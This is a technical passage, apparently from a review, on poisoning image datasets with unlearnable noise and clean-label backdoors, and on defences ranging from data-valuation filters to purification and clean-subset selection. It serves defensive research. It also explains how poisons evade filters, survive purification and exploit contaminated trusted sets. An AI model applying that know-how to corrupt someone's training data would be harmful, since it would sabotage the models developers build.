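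This attack would be hard for any distance-based score to detect. An average is a typical value, so filling a gap with it often brings a row closer to the rest of the data than the real value would. The damage comes from *which* rows have gaps, which can't be seen in any single row. Unlearnable examples are also hard to detect one at a time, because their noise does harm only by matching the labels across many images.

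### How far small changes can move the distance

No known study directly tests LAVA, SAVA or KAIROS on unlearnable examples. But the way LAVA's distance is defined limits how much these examples can change that distance.

Suppose an attacker moves every training image by at most r. The old transport plan may no longer be the cheapest, but it still delivers the right amount of mass to every trusted image, so the new distance can't exceed the cost of that plan. The feature distance between any matched pair has grown by at most r, by the triangle inequality. Each label distance is itself a transport distance between collections of images, so it has also grown by at most r, and it counts c times in the cost. This gives

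new distance ≤ old distance + (1 + c) × r

By the same argument in reverse, the distance can't fall by more than (1 + c) × r either. With LAVA's usual setting of c = 1, the limit is 2r in each direction.

If LAVA measured distances between raw pixels, r would be easy to calculate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the whole image move by

r = √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

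If corresponding colour values in two unrelated photographs typically differ by a quarter of the range, the photographs are √3072 × 0.25 ≈ 13.9 apart, which is eight times r. The nearest of 10,000 trusted images would be closer than that, so r would be more than an eighth of the distance to it, but r is probably still small compared with the variation among clean images.

The actual change is likely to be much smaller than the limit. To add the full 1.74 to a distance, the noise must point directly away from the trusted image. If the noise is perpendicular to the difference between the two images, the distance grows only from 13.9 to √(13.9² + 1.74²) ≈ 14.0. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

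Just and colleagues ran a similar test on a training set and a trusted set of 5,000 examples each, which started at a distance of 195.64. Adding small noise to the training features raised the distance by 0.98, or 0.5%. They present this as an advantage, because sellers can't change a dataset's value much by padding it with slightly altered copies. But it also suggests that someone could degrade the dataset with small changes that hardly affect its price. They don't give the size of the noise, so the result isn't directly comparable with a budget of 8/255.

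A filter ranks single images, so the change in each score matters too. In the exact transport problem, a training image's price is

f_i = the smallest value of (cost of matching i with j − g_j) over all trusted images j

If only a few images change and the trusted images' values g_j stay about the same, moving image i by a distance r changes f_i by at most slightly more than r. So a poisoned image can drop to the bottom of the ranking only if it was already close to the bottom or if clean images have very similar scores.

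Ranking the training images is no use if the attacker alters all of them. LAVA's calibrated gradients always average zero, so some images must rank last, but after those are dropped, the remaining images are still altered. Only the total distance could reveal the attack, and LAVA has no rule for when that distance is too large.

KAIROS has a natural cutoff at zero, so in principle it could reject the whole dataset. In the simplest case, all the trusted images are at one point and all the altered images are d kernel widths away, so every altered image gets a score of exp(−d²/2) − 1. If d is 1/8, the score is about −0.008, which is hardly larger in magnitude than the random error of 0.006 in the earlier example with 300 trusted images.

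### From pixels to features

LAVA measures distances between features, so the limit also depends on the feature extractor. If the features change by at most L per unit of change in the pixels, the limit becomes (1 + c) × L × r. Neural networks can be very sensitive to pixel changes in some directions, so L may be large and the limit may allow almost any change.

Whether the score exposes the poison then depends on how far the noise shifts an image's extracted features, compared with the distances between clean images. A small shift leaves the poison hidden. The noise could also move an image towards the middle of its own class, which would give it a better score than the clean original.

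A small pixel budget doesn't guarantee that a poison escapes LAVA, and results for one feature extractor may not apply to another. Just and colleagues found that different network designs worked about equally well as extractors, but they tested this only on wrong labels, where the attacker doesn't target any features.

### Why a small distance doesn't guarantee a good model

Under the theorem behind LAVA, a model's loss on trusted data is at most its training loss plus k × ε × W plus a term for inconsistent labels. Unlearnable examples don't contradict this bound, because a model that depends on faint noise has a large steepness ε.

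The earlier frog and truck example, with a real feature of ±1 and a faint feature of ±0.1, illustrates this. The faint feature always matches the label in the altered training data but is random in clean images. To turn the training set into a clean one, half the images must move by 0.2 along the faint feature, so the average feature distance is 0.1. The label distance between training and trusted images is also 0.1, both for frogs and for trucks. With c = 1, W is therefore 0.2, a tenth of the distance between the real feature's two values.

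In this example, the loss is the straight-line distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the right answer, so k is 1 and the largest possible loss is about 1.41. The labels are consistent between the two sets, so the theorem's last term is zero. The table compares two models for the same altered training data, one that ignores the faint feature and one that depends on it.

| | Model that ignores the faint feature | Model that depends on it |
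|---|---|---|
| Weight on the real feature | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Weight on the faint feature | 0 | 40 |
| Steepness ε | 0.8 | 14 |
| Training loss | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Theorem's limit on the clean loss | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| Actual clean loss | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The theorem gives a useful guarantee for the first model. For the second, it allows a loss of up to 2.8, twice the worst loss any model can have, so it guarantees nothing. Training favors the second model because its training loss is lower, and since the distance W is the same for both models, a developer who looks only at W has no warning.

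Results from real networks fit this explanation. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024) reports that models trained on unlearnable examples often classify new unlearnable examples more accurately than clean images. The new examples also contain the noise, so a model that depends on the noise still classifies them correctly. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) notes that high validation accuracy can mislead victims into thinking training has succeeded. This would happen if the validation images came from the same altered source as the training images.

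### Error-minimising and error-maximising noise

LAVA should score the two main kinds of unlearnable noise differently. Without a direct test, this is an inference from how each kind is made.

Error-minimising noise makes a surrogate model more confident in the correct label. If LAVA's extractor responds to the noise in the same way, an altered frog image moves closer to the typical trusted frog image and gets a better score. But Huang and colleagues train their surrogate on the noisy images, while LAVA trains its extractor on clean ones, so the extractor may not respond to the noise, in which case the score hardly changes. Either way, the poison would pass. LAVA would detect it only if the noise happened to push the image's features away from those of all the trusted images.

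Error-maximising noise should be easier to detect. If the attacker pushes only some of the dog images towards another class, LAVA may score them like ordinary labelling mistakes, many of which it detects. It would do worse if the other class were similar to dogs, just as it did poorly at detecting real cats among the dogs. An attacker who chooses the wrong class for each image could exploit this by picking a similar one.

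The prediction changes if the attacker alters the whole dataset and moves each class towards a different wrong class. Suppose every training image labelled "dog" now has the features of a cat. LAVA doesn't use the names of labels, so it places the training label "dog" very close to the trusted label "cat", and the transport plan can match the altered dogs with trusted cats while adding almost nothing to the total distance. If the attacker moves the other classes in the same way, the total distance stays small even though nearly every image appears to have the wrong label.

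The theorem still holds in this case because its last term, which counts training and trusted images that are close together but have different labels, becomes very large. The small distance therefore again guarantees nothing. Just and colleagues argue that this term should normally be small because the transport plan tends to match images with the same label, but that assumption fails when classes are completely exchanged.

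KAIROS should handle such an exchange better, because the classifier in its label term learns the class names from the trusted set. If that classifier identifies an altered dog as a cat, the label "dog" gets close to the maximum penalty of 1.41. But the label term makes up only 3% of the total score, so the penalty lowers the score by about 0.04 at most. Whether that is enough depends on how much the similarity scores of clean images vary.

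## Signs other than distance that reveal such poisons

LAVA and KAIROS measure where an image lies, not how a network learns from it. Unlearnable examples work only if a network can fit the noise much more easily than the content, and a developer can notice this by watching a model train. In the frog and truck example, the altered data lay close to the trusted data, yet a linear classifier could fit all of it, up from 90% before the alteration. The jump is much bigger with real photographs, because linear classifiers are poor at recognising what a photograph shows.

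### Data that are too easy to fit

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes a test based on how well a simple model fits the suspect dataset. The developer trains a linear classifier on the dataset and calls it poisoned if the classifier labels more than 70% of its own training images correctly. On clean CIFAR-10, the classifier gets about 47% right. A second version of the test uses a two-layer network. A three-layer network fits even clean data well, so the difference disappears. Neither version needs a trusted set, but the developer has to know roughly how well a simple network fits clean data of the same kind.

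The paper proves that a linear classifier can fit one type of altered data. Suppose the attacker uses one random pattern per class, and each value in a pattern is +ε or −ε with equal probability. With N images, C classes and d colour values per image,

probability that a linear classifier can fit every image ≥ 1 − N × C × (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

The bracket shrinks as d or ε grows, so the guarantee is stronger for larger images and budgets. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the guarantee is vacuous because the right-hand side, a lower bound on a probability, is about −845,000. With the same number of images and classes, the bound becomes positive only if the images are about 290 by 290 pixels or, at CIFAR-10's image size, if the noise reaches about 73/255, which anyone could see. The theorem also doesn't cover noise computed separately for each image.

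The experiments are more convincing. In one experiment, the researchers added a random pattern for each class to the CIFAR-10 images, within the 8/255 budget, and used the same patterns as the weights of a linear classifier. It classified 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. Multiplying a pattern by itself, value by value, and summing the products gives 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0, while two different random patterns typically give a sum within about 0.05 of zero. Image content also affects the classifier's scores, but it rarely outweighed the 3.0.

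The table shows how much of its own training data each simple network could fit. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two layers | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Random pattern per class | 100% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 83.9% |
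| Error-maximising | 82.5% | 97.5% | 37.4% | 83.3% |
| Error-minimising, robust version | 78.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 89.9% |

The linear classifier misses two kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, but the two-layer network detects all of them. This fits the objection that not all unlearnable noise is linearly separable.

In the paper's other test, the developer trains a full-sized network, a ResNet-18, on images with every colour value lowered by half the range, then tests it on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. Accuracy is only 49% on clean CIFAR-10, because the shift ruins much of what the network learned about the content. It rises to 98% to 100% on the altered versions, so the noise must be a strong enough feature for the network to recognise despite a shift many times larger than the noise itself.

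This second test also works on partly altered data. With 60% of the images altered, accuracy was above 70% for all five kinds of noise tried. With 40% altered, it was above 70% for only two, by less than two points. Missing such data matters mainly to a buyer who pays for each image, since the 60% of images that are clean are enough to train a good model.

There is little evidence on false alarms. None of the three clean datasets in the study crossed the 70% threshold, but all three were hard for simple networks. A linear classifier correctly labels over 90% of the clean handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard dataset, so the test would wrongly flag MNIST as poisoned. The result also applies to the whole dataset, so a developer can't use it to find which images to remove.

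### Sorting a mixed dataset

*Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* tries to pick out the individual images. Its starting point is that a network trained on a mixture of clean and altered images learns the altered ones first. When half the data carried error-minimising noise, accuracy on unseen altered images came close to 100% within a handful of passes, while accuracy on clean images rose slowly. The filter uses this gap as follows:

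1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train a network briefly on one half.
2. Test it on the other half. An image that it gets wrong is probably clean, so change the label from, say, "frog" to "clean frog".
3. Repeat with new random halves. For CIFAR-10, the network now has 20 classes to choose from. The images labelled "clean frog" teach it to put other clean frogs there too, which widens the gap.
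4. Once during the process, train a network only on the images that are still under suspicion and test it on those set aside as clean. Return any that it classifies correctly to the suspects.
5. Stop when fewer than 2% of the images change label in a round.

The paper reports the average of two error rates, the share of clean images wrongly flagged and the share of poisons missed, so guessing would score 50%. However, the printed rates match the printed accuracies only if they are shares of the groups the filter produced, such as the share of poisons among the images it called clean. The table shows the published averages for CIFAR-10 alongside the share of all poisons found, recalculated under that interpretation.

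| Share of data altered | Error-minimising: published error | Error-minimising: poisons found | Autoregressive: published error | Autoregressive: poisons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.4% | about 18% | 49.0% | about 2% |
| 40% | 7.9% | about 72% | 41.5% | about 0% |
| 60% | 4.0% | about 97% | 36.9% | about 2% |
| 80% | 1.5% | nearly 100% | 21.7% | about 98% |

The filter works very well on error-minimising noise once most of the data are altered. When only 20% are altered, the published error looks low, but the filter finds fewer than one in five poisons, probably because there are too few altered images for the network to learn the noise first.

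Autoregressive noise mostly goes undetected. The 98% in the last row is misleading because the filter also flagged about four fifths of the clean images, and flagging everything would have worked nearly as well. Yet the shift test gave over 90% accuracy on a dataset containing only autoregressive examples. Noise that is obvious when it covers the whole dataset can therefore be very hard to find when clean images are mixed in.

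For comparison, the paper also reports results for Deep k-NN, which checks whether an image's neighbours in feature space share its label. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 38.5%, against 17.5% for iterative filtering. Deep k-NN did better when the numbers of altered and unaltered images were fairly balanced. Its average error was about 35% when 40% or 60% of the data were altered, compared with about 44% when 20% were altered and 41% when 80% were.

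### Traces in the features of the trained model

A backdoor that needs only 25 images barely changes how easy a dataset is to fit, so defenders look for other signs. Two well-known methods, both from 2018, train a model on the suspect data and then examine the features it computes for the images in each class.

- **Activation clustering** splits the features of each class into two groups. In a clean class, the two groups tend to be similar in size and hard to separate. A small, tight group suggests a poison.
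- **Spectral signatures** finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. It scores each image by the square of its distance from the class average along that direction, and removes the images with the highest scores.

Neither needs a trusted set, which *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* describes as the main advance of activation clustering over earlier outlier detectors. LAVA's feature extractor learns only from trusted images, so it may not respond to a trigger that is absent from them. A model trained on the poisoned data, however, has learned to use the trigger, so the trigger should show up in its features.

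A small calculation shows when spectral signatures can work. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, and the features of the clean ones vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The trigger moves the poisoned images by 10 along one direction. If a share p of the class is poisoned, the variance along that direction is

1 + p × (1 − p) × 10²

With 250 poisoned images, p is 5% and the variance is 5.75, so the direction stands out clearly. With 25, the number *Narcissus* uses, the variance is only 1.5. Real features vary more in some directions than in others. If the difference between flying and perching birds produces a variance of 3, the method picks that direction instead of the poisoned one and removes unusual clean birds.

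Both methods are less reliable when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, because the images then differ from the rest of their class only in the trigger. Training may even hide the poison, as it did with gradient matching, by pulling the altered images' features into the class they were labelled with. Researchers have also defeated both methods with attacks trained to make the features of poisoned and clean images overlap.

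A filter can also find many poisons without stopping the attack. Dao and colleagues, who used real sunglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition model, report that representative defences can't easily stop their attack. One possible reason is that the attack still works with fewer poisoned photographs. When they poisoned 10% of the target person's photographs by gradient matching, with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for all five pairs of people. With half as many poisoned photographs, it still succeeded at least 85% of the time. A filter that caught half the poisoned photographs in the larger attack would therefore probably leave a working backdoor.

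Some of the photographs that help this attack aren't poisoned. In the pair where the second person may already have worn similar glasses, the success rate fell sharply when Dao and colleagues removed the training photographs with strong trigger features. Other objects and other people also sometimes set off the backdoor by accident, which could reveal the attack after training.

### Repairing images instead of discarding them

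Filtering is pointless if every image is altered, because removing the altered images would remove the whole dataset. The developer can instead find other data or try to remove the noise. Removing the noise doesn't require knowing which images are altered, but it can also damage clean images.

Yu and colleagues tested several repairs, including their own method based on a variational autoencoder, against eight kinds of unlearnable noise on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images. The last column shows how much accuracy a developer loses by applying each repair to clean training data.

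| Repair | Mean accuracy on altered data | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 94.6% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 38.3% | 92.7% |
| Fewer colour levels | 52.8% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial augmentation | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| Adversarial training | 74.7% | 85.2% |
| JPEG compression | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Diffusion purification | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 90.0% | 93.3% |

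JPEG compression works surprisingly well for a method that takes so little computation. It saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and much of the noise consists of such detail. But compression strong enough to work also degrades the picture, which lowers accuracy on clean data by nine points.

Adversarial training restored accuracy to about 84% on average for seven of the eight kinds of noise, but accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut was only 9.5%. That attack changes a single pixel per image, often to the brightest or darkest value possible. Adversarial training doesn't help against such a large change because it teaches a model to ignore small changes to many pixels.

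### Why an autoencoder removes the noise first

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds the image from that code. A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the code and a penalty for codes that deviate from a standard bell curve. Increasing this penalty limits how much information the code can carry. Yu and colleagues found that, at the same picture quality, an autoencoder removed more of the harmful noise than JPEG did.

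Their explanation starts from one feature and two classes. Let r be half the distance between the class averages, divided by the spread within a class. A good shortcut has a large r, because it separates the classes sharply. They prove that the penalty for storing such a feature satisfies

ln(1 + r²)/2 − ln 2 ≤ penalty ≤ ln(1 + r²)/2

and that it always rises with r. At r = 1 the penalty is at most 0.35. At r = 10 it is between 1.6 and 2.3. An autoencoder with a tight limit therefore can't keep the sharpest features intact, and those are the ones that make strong shortcuts. The proof covers an idealised feature, not a real photograph, and Yu and colleagues point out that error-maximising noise may not be as uniform within a class as other kinds. In practice, their method still restored accuracy to 90% on it.

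The full method has two stages. In the first, a tight limit makes the rebuilt images so blurry that most of the noise remains in the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A second decoder learns to predict that noise from the image's code and class, and the developer subtracts the prediction. In the second stage, the developer trains a new autoencoder on the resulting images, with a looser limit, subtracts the predicted noise again, and keeps the rebuilt images. Mean accuracy was 80.5% without the first stage and 36.2% without the second.

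To check that the method had isolated the noise, Yu and colleagues added the error-minimising noise it predicted to clean CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on these images classified 9.6% of the clean test images correctly. The method can therefore make unlearnable examples as well as repair them, and they report that it can make them when given only 1% of an altered dataset.

The results are weaker on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 9% to 66% when the data was poisoned, but lowered it from 78% to 71% when the data was clean. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy under poisoning from 5% to 75%, compared with 58% for adversarial training.

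### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To purify an image, the developer adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses the model to remove the noise. The model must be trained on suitable clean images. In the comparison above, the model was trained on clean CIFAR-10, which a developer with only an altered copy wouldn't have.

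Purifying everything can be worse than doing nothing. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* reports the following mean accuracies over five kinds of noise:

| Share of data altered | No repair | Purify every image | Purify only the images that the filter flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.8% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 90.6% |

Purifying every image blurs the clean ones, which were enough to train a good model before blurring. Detection lets the developer purify only the flagged images. It is useful even with some mistakes, because a wrongly flagged clean image stays in the training set and loses only a little quality.

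### Augmentation

Developers routinely train on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of their images, which is called augmentation. Unlearnable noise still works after ordinary cropping and flipping, but stronger changes can stop it from acting as a shortcut for the model. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* uses its own detector to judge when this has happened. Under strong cropping and colour changes, a two-layer network could fit only 27% of CIFAR-10, with or without error-minimising noise.

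A ResNet-18 trained with these changes reached 76% accuracy on error-minimising data. Accuracy rose to 88% when the researchers also added a small amount of extra noise to each image, computed to make the image harder for a two-layer network to classify. With the extra noise alone, accuracy was only 11%. The combination reached only 61% on error-maximising noise, perhaps because that noise contains real features of other classes, which survive the changes just as the image's own content does.

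UEraser, an adversarial augmentation method, makes several randomly distorted copies of each image and trains the model on the copy with the highest loss. Yu and colleagues measured 49% on autoregressive noise, while *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) reports 89%. Yu and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data and Dang and colleagues for 200, which probably explains much of the difference. The 65% in the earlier table may therefore understate what the method can do with longer training.

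Dang and colleagues tried to improve on random distortions by learning which ones to use. They trained a surrogate model on the altered data until it depended on the shortcut, then froze it. They searched 17 or 18 standard image operations, such as rotation and blurring, for the combinations that most increased the surrogate's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. If the surrogate relies only on the shortcut, whatever increases its loss should also destroy the shortcut.

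The table shows how well the distortions learned on error-minimising noise worked on three kinds of noise, compared with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser's fixed set.

| Noise | Learned distortions | Random distortions | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| NTGA, computed on a simplified model of network training | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
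| Autoregressive | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |

The learned distortions beat random ones by less than three points on the noise they were made for, and not at all when the developer trained a ResNet-50. They hardly helped on autoregressive noise. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on NTGA data, accuracy rose from 55% to 86%, so the method can adapt to a known kind of noise. A developer who doesn't know what was added would do better with the older fixed set. With a ResNet-18, that set did best on five of the six kinds of noise tested and was less than a point behind random distortions on the sixth.

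### A backdoor that survives purification

Small changes to an image should also disrupt a faint trigger, but a backdoor can be made with this in mind. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, consider a developer who has few photographs and uses an image generator to make more. The attacker controls the generator. Instead of adding a pattern to the finished picture, they change the generator's internal description of it partway through, then let the remaining steps turn the result into a realistic image. With z as the internal description, the change is

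new z = (1 + w) × z + b

The attacker adjusts w and b until a surrogate model assigns the resulting images to the target class, then uses the same w and b for every poisoned image.

Xiang and colleagues started with 100 photographs per class, generated four times as many, and poisoned 20% of the target class. They then applied DataElixir, a diffusion-based purifier designed to remove backdoors.

| Dataset | Attack success before purification | After purification |
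|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet subset, ten classes | 72.4% | 51.2% |
| CelebA subset (faces) | 97.6% | 81.5% |

A likely reason is that a diffusion model generates the trigger. A purifier of the same general type is good at removing what such a model wouldn't produce, but may leave this trigger in place as ordinary image content. The attack's inventors ran the test themselves and tried only one purifier, so stronger settings might work better. Still, an attack success rate above 50% is far too high to rely on purification alone.

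### Whether a poison can be both durable and hard to detect

The noise has to be strong to survive a repair, and strong noise should be easier to detect. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* gives this idea some mathematical support. It proves that if noise with budget e is enough to make a dataset linearly separable, then for any η, noise with budget e + η can keep it linearly separable even after adversarial training has moved every colour value by up to η. The extra η offsets the defender's changes. But the simplest detector tests for linear separability, so it catches noise made this way.

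Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the first half of the argument. Against error-minimising noise of 8/255, adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 left accuracy at 10%. A budget of 4/255 raised it to 70%, and 6/255 raised it to 77%. Larger budgets then lowered accuracy, to 62% at 16/255.

The theorem shows that one durable kind of noise is easy to detect, but other durable kinds may not be. The table offers a rough check using results from the two other papers. It compares the error of iterative filtering when 60% of the data are altered with the accuracy that Yu and colleagues restored on fully altered data. A poison that beat both defences would have a high error in the second column and low accuracy in the others.

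| Noise | Filter's error | Accuracy after JPEG | Accuracy after autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 4.0% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 5.2% | 77.3% | 89.0% |
| Synthetic | 6.4% | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| Error-minimising, robust version | 14.5% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Autoregressive | 36.9% | 85.0% | 91.8% |

The JPEG results fit the pattern. The two kinds of noise that best survive compression are easy to find, and autoregressive noise, which is the hardest to find, is among the easiest to remove. The robust version of error-minimising noise fits less well, because it is harder than the ordinary version both to find and to remove with the autoencoder. On CIFAR-100 the linear detector missed it, although the two-layer network caught it. For these attacks there seems to be a trade-off between evading detection and resisting removal, but it isn't strict, and none of them was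 designed to do both.

Xiang and colleagues' backdoor is a more serious exception. It survived purification and also evaded Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for an unusually small pattern that sends every image to one class. Twenty people who tried to pick the poisoned picture out of five were wrong 80% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. But the attack required poisoning a fifth of the target class, which is enough for the poisoned images to stand out as a group in the model's features. Xiang and colleagues didn't test it against spectral signatures or activation clustering.

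## Weak points in the trusted set and in the score

Filters that compare training data with a trusted set need that set to be clean. If all of a developer's images come from one untrusted source, such as the internet, the trusted set has to come from there too and may contain some of the poison. The scores are another weak point, because a seller whose pay depends on them has a reason to inflate them.

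### When poison gets into the trusted set

The simple case used earlier for KAIROS, with all clean images at one point and all poisoned images at a distance d, shows how much contamination matters. Let p be the poison's share of the training data and t its share of the trusted set. The gap between the scores of clean and poisoned images is then

2 × (p − t) × (1 − exp(−d²/2))

If the trusted set is clean, t is zero and the gap is the same as before. If the developer picks the trusted set at random from the training data, t is about equal to p and the gap disappears. If t is larger than p, the poisoned images score higher than the clean ones. When the poison is rare, one poisoned image in the trusted set is enough to cause this reversal. The 25 *Narcissus* images in CIFAR-10 make p 0.05%, but just one of them in a trusted set of 300 makes t 0.33%. A random sample of 300 has about a 14% chance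 of containing at least one.

Defences that don't use data valuation are just as sensitive. In the Meta-Sift paper, Zeng and colleagues contaminated the trusted sets of five such defences. One poisoned image among 100 cut a detector's success at finding stamped images from 99.95% to 3%. Another defence removes backdoors from trained models. Eight poisoned images among 1,000 raised the success rate of attacks on the repaired model from 13% to 82%.

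Paying people to check the images doesn't reliably keep poison out of a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisons when only the label was wrong, but missed over 86% when the attack altered the picture and kept the correct label. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so a set they approved after such an attack would still be about 9.5% poison. This casts doubt on the cheap crowdsourced trusted set that Just and colleagues had in mind, although poisons may be easier to see in larger pictures than in CIFAR-10's tiny ones.

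### Picking a clean subset automatically

A trusted set can be much smaller than the training set, so the developer needs only a few hundred or a few thousand images that are almost certainly clean and doesn't have to find every poison. Meta-Sift looks for these clean images by splitting the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. The idea is that a model trained only on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones.

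Trying every split is impossible, so each image i gets a weight v_i between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part and 0 fully in the test part. This gives two nested problems:

- **Inner problem:** find the model that minimises the sum of v_i × (loss on image i).
- **Outer problem:** find the weights that maximise the sum of (1 − v_i) × (that model's loss on image i).

In practice, the method works as follows:

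1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the data once more in batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, see how the weights should change to increase the outer sum, adjust them, and then take the real training step. A small network computes each weight from the image's loss, which avoids having to adjust 50,000 separate numbers.
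3. Repeat both steps with different random seeds to get five classifiers, each with its own weighting network.
4. Give each of them a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image, average the resulting weights, and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

Stopping after a single pass matters because the outer problem alone would favor moving more and more images into the test part. It also makes the method fast. Selecting from CIFAR-10 took about eight minutes, while training an ordinary model took 90.

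Zeng and colleagues compared Meta-Sift with five older ways of ranking images by how suspicious they look. Each method chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 per class. In the attack shown here, the attacker altered a tenth of the dog class and left the labels correct. The table shows how many of the 100 dog images chosen by each method were poisoned.

| Images chosen | Label-consistent backdoor | *Narcissus* | Feature collision |
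|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Closest to the class average in pixels | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Closest to a typical class image reconstructed from a trained model | 8 | 100 | 27 |
| Lowest spectral-signature scores | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Highest loss early in training | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Highest influence on their own loss | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| By Meta-Sift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all twelve attacks tried on CIFAR-10, including those with wrong labels, the five older methods did worse than random selection in 25 of 60 cases and chose a fully clean set in only one. Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images with no poison under every one of the twelve attacks, and its choices were also free of poison in tests on traffic signs, faces and three subsets of ImageNet.

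The 100 in the table is the most striking failure. The model had trained on the poisoned data, so the "typical dog" reconstructed from it probably contained the *Narcissus* trigger, and the images closest to that dog were the poisoned ones. In this case the poisoned images looked more typical of their class than clean images did, but that doesn't show the same would happen with LAVA, whose feature extractor trains only on trusted images.

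Meta-Sift's clean record is strong evidence that it works at this poison level, since 100 randomly chosen dog images would include no poison only about once in 40,000 times. The evidence is weaker at the lowest level tested, 1% of the class, where a random choice would be clean about 36% of the time. With only the 25 poisoned images that *Narcissus* needs, a random choice would be clean 60% of the time. A developer who wants only a small trusted set may therefore get a clean one by luck when the poison is very rare.

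The three attacks in the table are the only clean-label ones in the selection tests. The label-consistent backdoor appears only on CIFAR-10, because it didn't work well enough on the other datasets. Zeng and colleagues didn't include unlearnable examples, which would often violate Meta-Sift's assumption that most images in every class are clean. When the attacker poisoned half the target class with *Narcissus*, about 29% of the images chosen from that class were poisoned.

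### Attacks designed against Meta-Sift

It isn't obvious why Meta-Sift works on *Narcissus*. The trigger makes a network more confident in the correct class, so a model trained on clean dogs should have a low loss on the altered ones. One of the paper's two main adaptive attacks lowers the loss further by adding noise to each poisoned image until a model trained on clean data has almost no loss on it. In the other attack, the noise raises the weight that five already trained copies of Meta-Sift's networks give the image. The developer then trains new networks on the disguised data.

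Meta-Sift still selected no poison in either case. This is reassuring, but the first disguise should have worked if the method depended only on a clean model's loss. Until there is a better explanation for this result, it's hard to predict when the method will fail.

The disguises also cut the success rate of *Narcissus*, the only clean-label attack in these tests, from 100% to 6% with the first kind of noise and 10% with the second. BadNets, which changes the labels, still succeeded about 90% of the time. Meta-Sift has therefore not been tested on a clean-label poison that was both disguised and effective. An attacker could try to optimise for both disguise and effectiveness, or could compute new noise each time the developer retrains. Zeng and colleagues call the design of a practical adaptive attack an open question.

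### How large the trusted set has to be

Meta-Sift can reliably pick out clean data only in small amounts. On a set of 39,209 traffic-sign images poisoned with *Narcissus*, its precision stayed high for selections of up to about 2,000 images. That would be enough for KAIROS, which usually had 300 trusted examples in its own tests, but not for LAVA, which had 10,000. Choosing 10,000 images at random wouldn't be safe either, because if CIFAR-10 contained 25 poisons, the sample would include five on average and would almost never be clean.

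Using Meta-Sift's choices as the reference for a distance creates another problem. The method tends to select images that keep a high weight when cropped, rotated or blurred, so it may pick unusually easy ones. LAVA could then assign low values to clean but unusual images because the trusted set has too few like them. Zeng and colleagues didn't test Meta-Sift with a valuation method.

Zhu and colleagues tested how the size of the trusted set affects detection on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. They corrupted a fifth of the training reviews by replacing words at random (the caption of their figure says wrong labels instead), then measured what share of the lowest-scoring fifth was corrupted. Random scores would give 20%. To reach 77%, LAVA needed 9,000 trusted reviews and KAIROS needed 30.

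If IMDB is a guide, the comparisons made with 300 trusted examples, including those on stamped images and writing-style triggers, gave KAIROS ten times as many as it needs and LAVA a thirtieth of what it needs. The comparisons are fair for a developer who has only 300 trusted examples, but they show little about which method is better at finding poisons when a developer has 10,000.

The mathematics predicts a difference in this direction. The random error in an MMD shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples halve it. Halving the error in an exact Wasserstein distance between vectors of n numbers can take up to 2^n times as many examples, which is about 1,000 times when n is 10. The smoothing in LAVA reduces this problem but introduces another error.

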